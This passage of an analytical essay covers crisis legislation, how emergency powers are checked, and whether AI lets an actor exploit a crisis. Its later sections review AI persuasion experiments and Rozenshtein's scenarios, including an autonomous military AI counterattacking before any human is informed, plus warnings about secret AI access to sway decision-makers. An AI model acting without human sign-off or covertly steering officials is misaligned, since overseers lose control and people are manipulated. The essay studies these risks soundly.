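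Romano attributes only part of this to urgency. She finds that crisis laws tend to come from more liberal Congresses, with large and united House majorities that can pass a bill without the other party, and that they follow heavier press coverage of banking. On this account, the content of a crisis law depends a good deal on who holds power when the crisis comes. The 2008 bank rescue fits this pattern poorly, because Democrats controlled the House but did not want to pass such an unpopular bill without Republican votes.

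### Is there a regular pattern at all?

Other scholars of financial law doubt that crises have such a regular effect. They point to seven major statutes, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act. Crises led to some of these laws, but so did close elections and a giant bank merger, and hardly anyone could have predicted which events would lead to legislation. Advocates seldom got their proposals through unchanged, because they had to rework them to hold together temporary coalitions, which sometimes broke up while Congress was still debating the bill. As a result, the laws often contained new kinds of institution that nobody had planned at the start.

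The cases partly support each side. The PATRIOT Act included powers that police had sought for years, much as Romano would expect. By contrast, Congress added new powers, new overseers and $150 billion in tax breaks to the Treasury's 2008 request.

The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Romano finds that crisis laws differ from other laws, while her critics find that crises are one of several causes of major laws. Both findings can be true, but the critics' finding is hard to reconcile with Romano's statement that major financial legislation is "invariably" driven by crises.

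Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont raise an even broader doubt in *Policymaking in times of crisis* (2025), which introduces 14 studies in a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*. They conclude that crises can open windows for change but can also reinforce inertia or produce merely symbolic responses, and that policymaking in a crisis may not be very different from policymaking at other times. Baumgartner already had reason to expect this, because he has long argued that governments ignore most issues most of the time and lurch from one urgent problem to the next, so that some kind of crisis is always under way.

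Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont describe a study of more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings, including three national crises. Prime ministers rarely used their power to change the agenda at the last minute. According to the study, this was because the coalition parties had bargained over the agenda and a sudden change would have upset the deal.

Another, by Shafi and Mallinson, compares responses to COVID-19 in 80 countries. Policy changed in similar bursts everywhere, although one would expect more uneven change in federal systems and multiparty governments, where more people can block a decision. This suggests that urgency overrode the usual obstacles to deciding. But federal countries had significantly higher death rates, perhaps because they found it harder to coordinate and carry out their decisions.

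A study of European budgets found that governments cut spending after the eurozone crisis but invested during the pandemic, and that the size and direction of the changes depended partly on the parties in office and on EU fiscal rules. A crisis may therefore make a large decision possible without determining its content.

Most of the 14 studies deal with budgets, agendas and public opinion, which change over months or years. Their results are a good reason not to assume that a crisis always transforms politics, but they are much weaker evidence against the idea that political decisions are occasionally made in a week.

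### The crises after which nothing passed

The table has a selection problem. Almost every row ends with a decision because people remember and study the emergencies that produced one. Even if every famous emergency law followed a week of public alarm, that would be weak evidence that alarm produces laws if most alarming weeks end without one.

Posner and Vermeule compared two crises that both led to legislation, and they warn that generalising from two is dangerous. Romano compares laws with other laws, so her results do not measure how often a crisis leads to a law. A better test would begin with a list of alarming events, chosen by deaths or financial losses without regard to what followed, and count how many led to a major decision and how quickly. The 80-country study comes close, but it covers only COVID-19, which hardly any government could ignore, whereas legislatures can ignore most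 alarming events.

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama wanted a law, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, and two senators from opposite parties wrote a compromise. In April 2013 it won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed. The missing condition, in Posner and Vermeule's terms, was legislators' sense of their own ignorance. Senators had argued about guns for decades and saw no reason to defer to the president. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress passed a gun law within 32 days, but its negotiators had left out the wider background checks and settled for what 15 Republican senators would support.

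A freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill within a month and a committee approved it in May, but the full Senate never voted on it, probably because there was no deadline. Few people expected a second disaster within days, so opponents lost little by waiting.

Silicon Valley Bank failed five weeks after that derailment, and depositors at other banks might have panicked within hours. The deadline was short, but regulators used existing powers to arrange a rescue that weekend. This left Congress with little need to act, and it passed no major banking law.

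## What limited emergency powers afterwards, and how quickly

Almost every emergency power described so far was eventually limited, after delays ranging from two and a half hours in Seoul to more than 18 years for section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. The war authorization of 2001 is still in force. The table lists one check on each power. It also includes the emergencies that President Trump declared over the Mexican border in 2019 and over drugs and trade in 2025, because they show how hard it is to end an American emergency.

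| Power | What checked it | Delay | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martial law in Seoul, 3 December 2024 | Assembly vote, 4 December | 2½ hours | Soldiers had broken into the building |
| Order against Anthropic's models, 12 June 2026 | Withdrawal by the Commerce Department, 30 June | 18 days | Users had lost both models |
| US vaccinate-or-test rule, November 2021 | Supreme Court, January 2022 | About 10 weeks | Main requirements not yet enforced |
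| Bank rescue, 3 October 2008 | Finding of overpayment, February 2009 | 4 months | The Treasury had spent the money |
| Emergency tariffs, 1 February 2025 | Supreme Court, 20 February 2026 | Just over a year | Importers had paid more than $130 billion |
| Border emergency, 15 February 2019 | A new president, 20 January 2021 | 23 months | Military funds had gone to a border wall |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 25 March 2020 | Expiry, March 2022 | 2 years | The lockdowns were over |
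| Hungary's decree power, 30 March 2020 | Lapse after an election, 13 May 2026 | 6 years, with gaps | More than 1,000 decrees |
| Tonkin resolution, 7 August 1964 | Repeal, January 1971 | 6 years | A full-scale war |
| Reichstag fire decree, 28 February 1933 | Military defeat, May 1945 | 12 years | Dictatorship and a world war |
| Section 215, 26 October 2001 | Expiry, March 2020 | 18 years | Years of bulk collection of call records |
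| AUMF, 18 September 2001 | None so far | More than 25 years | Force in at least 22 countries |

A long delay is not always a failure, since Parliament chose a two-year limit for the Coronavirus Act and most of it ended on time. Whether the effects can still be reversed matters more than the length of the delay. Anthropic's customers regained access to its models, but repealing the Tonkin resolution could not undo the deaths in Vietnam.

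### Auditors, instalments, courts and elections

Auditors were examining the bank rescue within months, sooner than most courts or elections could have acted, but they had no power to stop a payment. The rescue law released the money in instalments, but Congress could block the last $350 billion only by passing a new law, so the House's vote against it had no effect. If the law had required both chambers to approve the instalment, that vote would have stopped it, though some members might have voted differently had it counted.

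Posner and Vermeule describe a cycle in which American courts stay quiet while an emergency is fresh and reassert themselves, at least symbolically, as fear fades. In 2003, for example, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to closed deportation hearings, even though lower courts disagreed about them, which is usually a reason for it to take a case. The cycle fits the detention cases after 2001 well, but it fits orders to American businesses less well. The Court took less than two months to rule against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, in the middle of a war, and it blocked the vaccination rule during a record wave of infections. Companies and state governments can sue within days, while prisoners at Guantánamo could not.

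An election can remove the person who declared an emergency, but the successor still has the power to declare one. President Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office, and Trump restored it on the first day of his second term.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet effect its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. He therefore expects some emergency powers to lapse. In *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* (2009), written during the bank rescues, he argues that hasty changes to institutions tend to become entrenched for years or decades.

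One reason emergency measures persist is that a crisis creates agencies whose staff depend on the new arrangements. The Transportation Security Administration, which Congress set up in November 2001 to screen airline passengers, employs tens of thousands of people. Emergency measures also create beneficiaries who vote. Econlib's *Government Growth* points out that New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. Higgs particularly emphasizes beliefs, arguing that people who have seen the government do something in a crisis find it easier to accept later.

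Powers also survive in old statutes and court rulings. Long after President Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act on the banks, the government relied on it to defend President Nixon's 1971 surcharge on imports, and an appeals court accepted that defense in 1975. Two years later Congress passed a narrower law for peacetime, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration later cited the 1975 ruling to defend tariffs under IEEPA.

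The ratchet is a doubtful explanation for why governments are large. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914. Staffing figures from the Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's journal, also cast doubt on the ratchet. The US federal government, which handles wars and bank rescues, grew from 1.9 million employees in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, more slowly than the population. State and local governments grew far more. These figures leave out contractors, and workforce size is a poor measure of legal power.

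Cowen's criticism leaves open what happens to particular emergency powers. Since 2001, some have ended and others have become permanent. The Treasury's authority to buy bank shares ended after two years, and no agency or large group of voters needed it to continue. The FBI uses its wider surveillance powers in everyday work and had a strong reason to defend them, and Congress made most of those in the PATRIOT Act permanent in 2006. Hungary's parliament copied the government's decree power into permanent law on the day the first emergency ended.

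Some measures last because they turn out to be useful. Britain kept remote court hearings after the pandemic, which is hard to count as a loss of liberty. Emergency powers can also create expectations that outlast them. The 2008 rescue programme was long over by 2023, but regulators still protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those with deposits far above the insurance limit.

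### How often sunset clauses work

Supporters of a temporary power usually win the vote to renew it. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for 26 years and then replaced it with a permanent law.

Most of the research consists of case studies of terrorism laws, so it cannot show how often emergency powers in general are renewed, but its findings are discouraging. Emily Berman, an American law professor, argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that deadlines on American surveillance powers had mostly failed to produce the informed review they were meant to ensure. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams reached a similar conclusion about Australia in *Sunset Clauses in Australian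 Anti-Terror Laws* (2012). A deadline makes legislators vote, but it does not give them the secret evidence they need to judge the power, and a member who votes against renewal still risks being blamed for the next attack.

Renewal deadlines have sometimes ended or narrowed emergency powers. In February 2007 the Canadian House of Commons refused to renew two powers from 2001, one to detain suspects preventively and the other to compel witnesses to testify. The Liberals, who had introduced them in government, were now in opposition and voted against them. Britain's power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days before charge, which Parliament had renewed every year, lapsed in January 2011 after a change of government, and the limit went back to 14 days. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended bulk collection of call records, also followed a deadline. In each case, either the government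 or what the public knew had changed since the original vote. When neither has changed, renewal debates seldom change the power much. In 2006, for example, Congress made only small amendments to section 215.

Canada later restored its powers. A later government with a majority already had a bill to do so, and brought the debate forward after the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013. The Commons passed the bill nine days after the attack.

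### The National Emergencies Act and the *Chadha* ruling

A wide range of American laws give the president extra powers during a national emergency. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one about dumping garbage at sea. In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from continuing like this. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, lists the act's three main safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would consider every six months whether to end it, and could end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers by simple majority and does not go to the president.

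The last safeguard was a "legislative veto", a device that Congress had put into many laws. The Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and immigration officials decided to let him remain. The House then voted to deport him under a law that allowed either chamber to overrule such decisions. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through a measure that passes both chambers and goes to the president for signature or veto. Congress then amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

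The border emergency shows the difference this made. Trump declared it on 15 February 2019, after Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall. According to Manne and Weinberger, in *Trust the Process*, the House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate agreed on 14 March by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day, and the House could not override him. Dayton (2023), in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, testimony to a House subcommittee, points out that under the original law the Senate's vote would have ended the emergency. It would then have lasted 27 days instead of continuing for 23 months until there was a new president.

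The six-month review has done little. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020) explains that both chambers treat it as a chance to vote if a member asks, not as a duty, and Dayton found that Congress had never voted on ending an emergency before 2019. Once a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, a committee has 15 calendar days to report it, but House leaders have avoided this deadline by changing which days count. In the Congressional Record's *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026), Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, complained of a procedural rule under which no day from 10 February to 31 July 2026 would count as a calendar day for certain emergencies, so the deadline could not expire during that period. Leaders had already blocked votes until the end of January in the same way.

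The House defeated the new rule, then voted 219–211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, a year after Trump had declared it. The Associated Press (2026) called the vote largely symbolic because the resolution still had to pass the Senate and then get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Congress has ended only one emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the one over COVID-19. Biden at first opposed the COVID-19 resolution but signed it on 10 April 2023, more than three years after the emergency was declared.

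The number of emergencies in force keeps growing. Aftergood (2019) reported 30 in February 2019 in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, and Little (2025) put the figure at around 40 in January 2025. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, of which presidents had made or renewed 47 within the past year. More than half of those 47 were over ten years old. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of November 1979, and the emergency of 14 September 2001 is also still in force. Presidents formally revoked 32 of the 91, but sometimes declared a replacement. The annual expiry rarely ends an emergency, and no more than 11 appear to have ended because a president did not renew them. One of the Iranian emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal was late.

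The problem is somewhat less serious than it looks from these numbers. Most of the emergencies allow sanctions on foreign governments, warlords or drug traffickers, and Congress has often told presidents to impose such sanctions. But a legislature used to dozens of routine emergencies may react slowly when a president uses one for a new purpose.

The ARTICLE ONE Act, a reform with support in both parties, would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. A Senate committee approved the bill 11–2 in July 2019, but only after exempting emergencies under IEEPA to protect sanctions. The amended bill would not have limited the 2025 tariffs, which were imposed under IEEPA.

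### The tariff ruling of February 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by, among other things, regulating imports. No president had used it for tariffs until February 2025, when Trump announced them on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. In April he cited the trade deficit to announce tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all countries. Neither problem was sudden, so a trigger is hard to identify. Declaring emergencies gave the president the legal power to act alone and immediately.

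On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government relied on two words in the law, "regulate" and "importation", separated by 16 others, and that they "cannot bear such weight". A tariff is a tax, and the constitution leaves the power to tax to Congress. The government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The IEEPA clause also covers exports, which the constitution forbids Congress to tax.

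Roberts and two other conservatives added that Congress would not hand over so important a power in vague language, and that emergency laws are no exception. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports, and that Congress knew of the 1975 ruling when it passed IEEPA. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in the majority, warned that unless courts demanded clear language, Congress might find it almost impossible to get such powers back.

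Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in the spring and summer of 2025 but put those rulings on hold during the appeals, so importers kept paying. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) records how much the tariffs changed before the Court ruled. Within days in April 2025, for instance, Trump raised the new tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then to 125 percent, bringing the total on most of them to 145 percent. By the time the Court ruled, the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Cato Institute, which opposed the tariffs, estimates that they cost the average household $1,000 in 2025.

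The Court did not say whether importers would get their money back. Kavanaugh noted that some of them might already have passed the cost on to customers. A refund to an importer does not automatically reach those customers. Trump ended the tariffs that day and announced new ones under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows at most 15 percent for up to 150 days. The government's lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that this section did not obviously apply to trade deficits. The Court had ruled only on the tariffs, so the emergency over the trade deficit continued, and Trump renewed it in March.

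The student-debt case of 2023 took a similar time to decide but ended very differently, because lower courts had blocked the plan before it cancelled any debt. A slow court therefore protects people much better when the measure is blocked while the case is pending.

### Ackerman's escalating majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a more demanding rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article written after the attacks of 2001. The president could declare an emergency alone, but it would lapse within a week or two unless a majority of the legislature approved it. Approval would extend it for about two months. Another two months would require 60 percent, the next two 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Ackerman reasoned that a president should be free to act while nobody knows whether a second attack is coming, but that longer-lasting powers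 should need support from well beyond the president's own party. South Africa's constitution already has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

Under the rule, the 2019 border emergency would have failed at the first vote because both chambers opposed it. The rule would have made less difference in Britain. Of the MPs who voted, 93 percent supported keeping the Coronavirus Act's powers in September 2020 and 86 percent did in March 2021, enough to clear even the highest threshold. A supermajority requirement helps limit emergency powers when a large minority objects, but does little when most legislators are afraid or agree with the government.

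The main objection is that the plan depends on a clear line between emergencies and normal government. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge made a version of this argument in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). Most of the PATRIOT Act changed ordinary law and needed no declared emergency, so Ackerman's votes would not have applied to it. A government could also restart the sequence of votes by declaring a new emergency. Viktor Orbán's allies had enough seats for the 60 percent vote but not for the 70 percent one, and in February 2021 his government ended one state of danger and declared another on the same day. Any workable version would have to forbid that while still allowing a new declaration after a second attack.

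### Which checks work in time

The checks that acted within a crisis window all withheld something the executive still needed. The House's first vote on the bank rescue and the Senate Democrats' two votes on the CARES Act came before the government paid out any money, and both bills changed as a result. In Seoul, the president had already declared martial law, but he needed the Assembly's consent to continue it and could not veto its decision. Courts acted in time when a measure had not yet taken effect, as with the vaccination rule.

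The other checks mostly repaired damage already done. Inspectors recovered some stolen money, *Boumediene* led to the release of detainees after almost seven years, and elections and repeals ended powers that leaders had already used to do what they most wanted. Sunset clauses usually act too late as well, because most run for years. A clause that runs for days or weeks can limit powers within the crisis window if the executive cannot renew them alone.

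A legislature in a hurry could therefore best protect itself by setting a very short first expiry and delaying the most drastic provisions until a court can hear a challenge. But a delay would have been useless in the week after Lehman failed, because the banks needed the money at once.

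## Whether an AI lead helps an actor anticipate and use a crisis

For a government to act in a crisis, somebody has to notice the trigger, draft a text, brief the people who will decide, persuade them, bargain with those who object, hold the votes or get the signature, and carry out the result. Current AI can do some of this work in a small fraction of the time people need, but it can do little about the bargaining and almost nothing about the votes. The value of an AI lead therefore depends on which step is delaying the decision.

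### Noticing, drafting and briefing

Governments already use AI to sift through information. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) mentions FBI software that rates thousands of tip-line calls a day for threat and credibility, and a Pentagon video-analysis system with which 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. An actor with such tools might spot a cyberattack hours before anyone else. Early detection would help little with many other triggers, because they become public almost at once, as the September 11 attacks and the failure of Lehman Brothers did.

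Foreseeing a crisis months ahead would help an actor more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some situations AI systems predict which research ideas will work better than human experts do. Predictions about political crises can't be tested as quickly or as often. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of forecasts about world events, the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best model in October 2025, though the institute's trend line projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Even an accurate forecast helps only if the actor uses it to prepare. The Treasury officials who wrote the "break the glass" memo foresaw the panic of 2008 five months ahead, but they still went to Congress with only a three-page proposal.

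AI saves the most time in drafting. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on stolen water meters, and told his colleagues only after they had passed it. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, and expected to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer thought a first draft should take about 20 minutes. These reports are about speed and ambition, and don't show whether the resulting rules are any good. The worst mistake in the CARES Act, the ban on asking some borrowers for tax transcripts, was well drafted, but a model might have warned against it if asked.

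AI may help the legislators who receive a rushed bill even more than the people who write it. With a bill like the PATRIOT Act, which made many small edits to older statutes, a current model could show a member of Congress within minutes how each statute would read if the bill passed. Anyone relying on legislators not to understand a bill would lose that advantage if the legislators used the tool and had enough time with the text to act on what they learned.

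### What the persuasion experiments found

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group, and models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3.

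Having the biggest model confers only a modest advantage in persuasion, and a poorer rival can make up much of it. Ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because their developer had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. With its help, a small free model that can run on a laptop did as well as a much larger commercial one. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than a point.

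In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. When the task was to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

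The advantage came from volume. AI replied instantly with almost 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and people could hardly tell when the claims were false. That is a serious weakness in a crisis window, because checking a claim often takes longer than making the decision, so false claims may go uncorrected until after the vote.

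The effects faded over the next five to ten months, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' disappearing. This is reassuring about elections a year away but much less so about a legislature that votes next week, since roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments remained after a month.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, after a conversation of about seven minutes. AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. An actor in a hurry would therefore probably do better to mobilise supporters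 than to convert opponents.

All these people were paid to take part in the conversation, and the researchers think that getting anyone to engage is the main obstacle outside a survey. But *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which dialogue with a chatbot worked no better than a single basic argument, whereas the 2025 study had found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. In both, tailoring added little. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain judge political outreach more harshly when it tries to persuade them and when it comes from an AI, so a campaign that used bots could lose goodwill.

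### How far this carries over to officials

A ministry or a faction that wants an emergency law has to win over legislators and officials. None of these experiments tested them, but there is some reason to expect that they would react similarly. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, summarise a review of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, though studies of elites tend to be small, so some real differences may have gone undetected. In five other experiments, the political scientist Bram found local politicians and state legislators about as willing as the public to entrench their own party's power.

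Experiments in actual legislatures give less reason to expect persuasion to work. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments in which three working lobbyists offered their expertise to members of two American state legislatures. Their lobbying had no detectable effect on the positions members took in public. A legislator may find an argument convincing in a survey and still vote with the party, because a vote has consequences that a survey answer doesn't.

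Access to officials matters too. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices, and found that influential officials were easier to see if the office knew the visitors were donors. AI-written messages can at least get replies. Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, describes a test in which researchers sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators, who answered 15.4 percent of those written by GPT-3, by now a very old model, and 17.3 percent of those written by people. But a legislator who answers an email may not change a vote because of it, and legislators who know that AI can write constituents' letters have good reason to discount a sudden flood of them.

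The experiments also paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Such persuaders matter most in a crisis. The June 2026 order against Anthropic began with a conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary, which a stranger could not have joined, however eloquent. In a crisis, AI is probably most useful for giving a well-connected person better arguments.

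An AI company could also influence decisions less visibly, through the tools officials use. An aide who has an hour to understand a bill may well ask a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the models could decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give them influence even if every politician had equal access. There is no evidence that a company has done this during an emergency.

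### Bargaining, voting and carrying out the decision

A model can list what each faction wants and write twenty compromises overnight, but it cannot make concessions for people who are unwilling to make them. For example, the PATRIOT Act's sunset clause was trivial to write, but it was hard to get the White House to accept one.

More draft bills could slow bargaining down. On Posner and Vermeule's account, the executive has an advantage in a crisis partly because it has the only proposal ready. If every committee and party can produce a full bill in a day, that advantage shrinks, but somebody still has to choose between the bills.

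A legislature's rules fix the time for voting, and better drafting does not shorten the US Senate's waiting periods. Where a standing emergency power exists, there may be no vote, and then the steps that AI shortens make up nearly the whole decision.

AI can also speed up the work of carrying out a decision, which could sometimes help a government keep closer to its promises. In 2008, software that could value thousands of pools of loans in a week might have let the Treasury buy mortgage assets, as it had told Congress it would. But governments could also use this capacity for harsher purposes. Rozenshtein reports that in 2025 the Trump administration used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign, and observes that similar methods could screen every email and memo in the government for dissent.

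### A 13-day window

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. Suppose a window closes 13 days after the trigger. Once a draft exists, briefing and bargaining take six days and voting takes three more, and none of the steps overlap. One team needs 30 days to write its bill. A second, equally skilled team uses AI and needs two days. A rival already has a finished draft.

| Team | Drafting | Briefing and bargaining | Votes | Total | Result |
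|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 days | 6 | 3 | 39 days | 26 days late |
| With AI | 2 days | 6 | 3 | 11 days | 2 days to spare |
| Rival with a draft ready | 0 days | 6 | 3 | 9 days | 4 days to spare |
| With AI, but unknown to legislators | 2 days | 10 | 3 | 15 days | 2 days late |

To succeed, a team has to finish its draft by day four. A team without AI must therefore start at least 26 days before the trigger, so it has to foresee the crisis or have another reason to write the bill. A team with AI can start two days after the trigger. In this example, AI replaces foresight and almost eliminates the advantage of a rival who foresaw the crisis.

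The last row assumes that legislators have never dealt with the team and take four more days to check its claims, which makes it miss the window. A better model could save at most the two days the team spends drafting, so the team would finish on day 13 at the earliest, with no room for a delayed vote. A good relationship with the committee chair would save four days.

Real negotiations overlap with drafting, which would help the slower teams. The result also depends on the length of the window. None of these teams would succeed in three days, the time Congress took to pass the AUMF. If they had the 45 days it took to pass the PATRIOT Act, all of them would succeed, and AI would make no difference to who got a bill through in time.

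### Rozenshtein's 48-hour emergency

Presidents can often act without a bill. Rozenshtein, who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues that AI will enlarge their emergency powers by giving foreign adversaries new means of attack, which provide a reason to declare an emergency, and by giving the president new means of surveillance and control, which make those powers more effective. He says this doesn't require superintelligence and could happen with the tools of 2025 or the next few years.

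In his scenario, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, the financial system or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, and the constitutional powers of the office. AI systems then monitor all network traffic, screen financial transactions and check that infrastructure companies comply. The crisis may be over in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, so it is already in place when the next emergency begins. Congress is too slow to intervene, secrecy hides the details, and judges tend to defer when a president cites national security. Eventually the president's own AI systems may also assess the threats and so help determine what counts as an emergency.

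In another of his scenarios, even the president has no part in the decision. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military AI probes the controls of the eastern power grid. An American system detects the probe within milliseconds and selects a counterattack under rules that officials approved in advance. Three minutes later it has disabled foreign air defences. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president is told at breakfast.

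Much of this fits the record. Presidents do act within a day under standing powers, and the NSA kept collecting call records for years after the emergency that prompted it. Rozenshtein is less convincing when he says that emergencies used to be rare and short and that AI breaks this pattern. As he notes himself, presidents already had dozens of emergencies in force without AI. AI would make a dormant power easy to use against everyone. Courts have also been a little less deferential than he feared. Four months after the lecture, the Supreme Court rejected the tariffs that he cites as an example of emergency power, but it took a year to do so, which is too slow to help in a 48-hour emergency.

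His remedies include a 30- or 60-day limit on emergency declarations unless they are renewed, congressional approval before the executive deploys highly capable AI, and an inspector general with the technical staff to examine secret systems. He acknowledges that a president can veto the laws and classify the systems, and that the human who is supposed to approve each decision may simply click "yes".

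### Rivals, overseers and the length of a lead

An AI lead is an advantage only over people who lack comparable AI. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches of government, and giving citizens and civil society timely access to systems that can detect and contest unlawful uses. Rozenshtein proposes rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Such help works only if legislators want it; a better analyst would not have made Congress ask for the ships' logs before it passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in 1964.

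Leads may also be short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best commercial ones by about four months. That is still nine times as long as the window in the example, so a whole crisis could begin and end within one lead. But a model that is four months old can also draft a bill in two days. For most of the work described here, the larger gap is between people who use AI well and people who hardly use it. A parliament whose staff are not allowed to put confidential documents into a chatbot could fall behind a lobbying firm that rents the same model.

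This could change if AI comes to do most AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation might make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if recent estimates held and nothing else slowed it. At that pace, a four-month lead would be worth more than three years of progress at today's rate. They also warn that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think the others, and that people with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. The experiments on citizens lend some support to this possibility, but the lobbying experiments lend very little.

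### Ideas "lying around"

Most people who prepare for a crisis do so openly, and many consider it a duty. They usually cite the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should keep alternatives alive until the politically impossible became inevitable.

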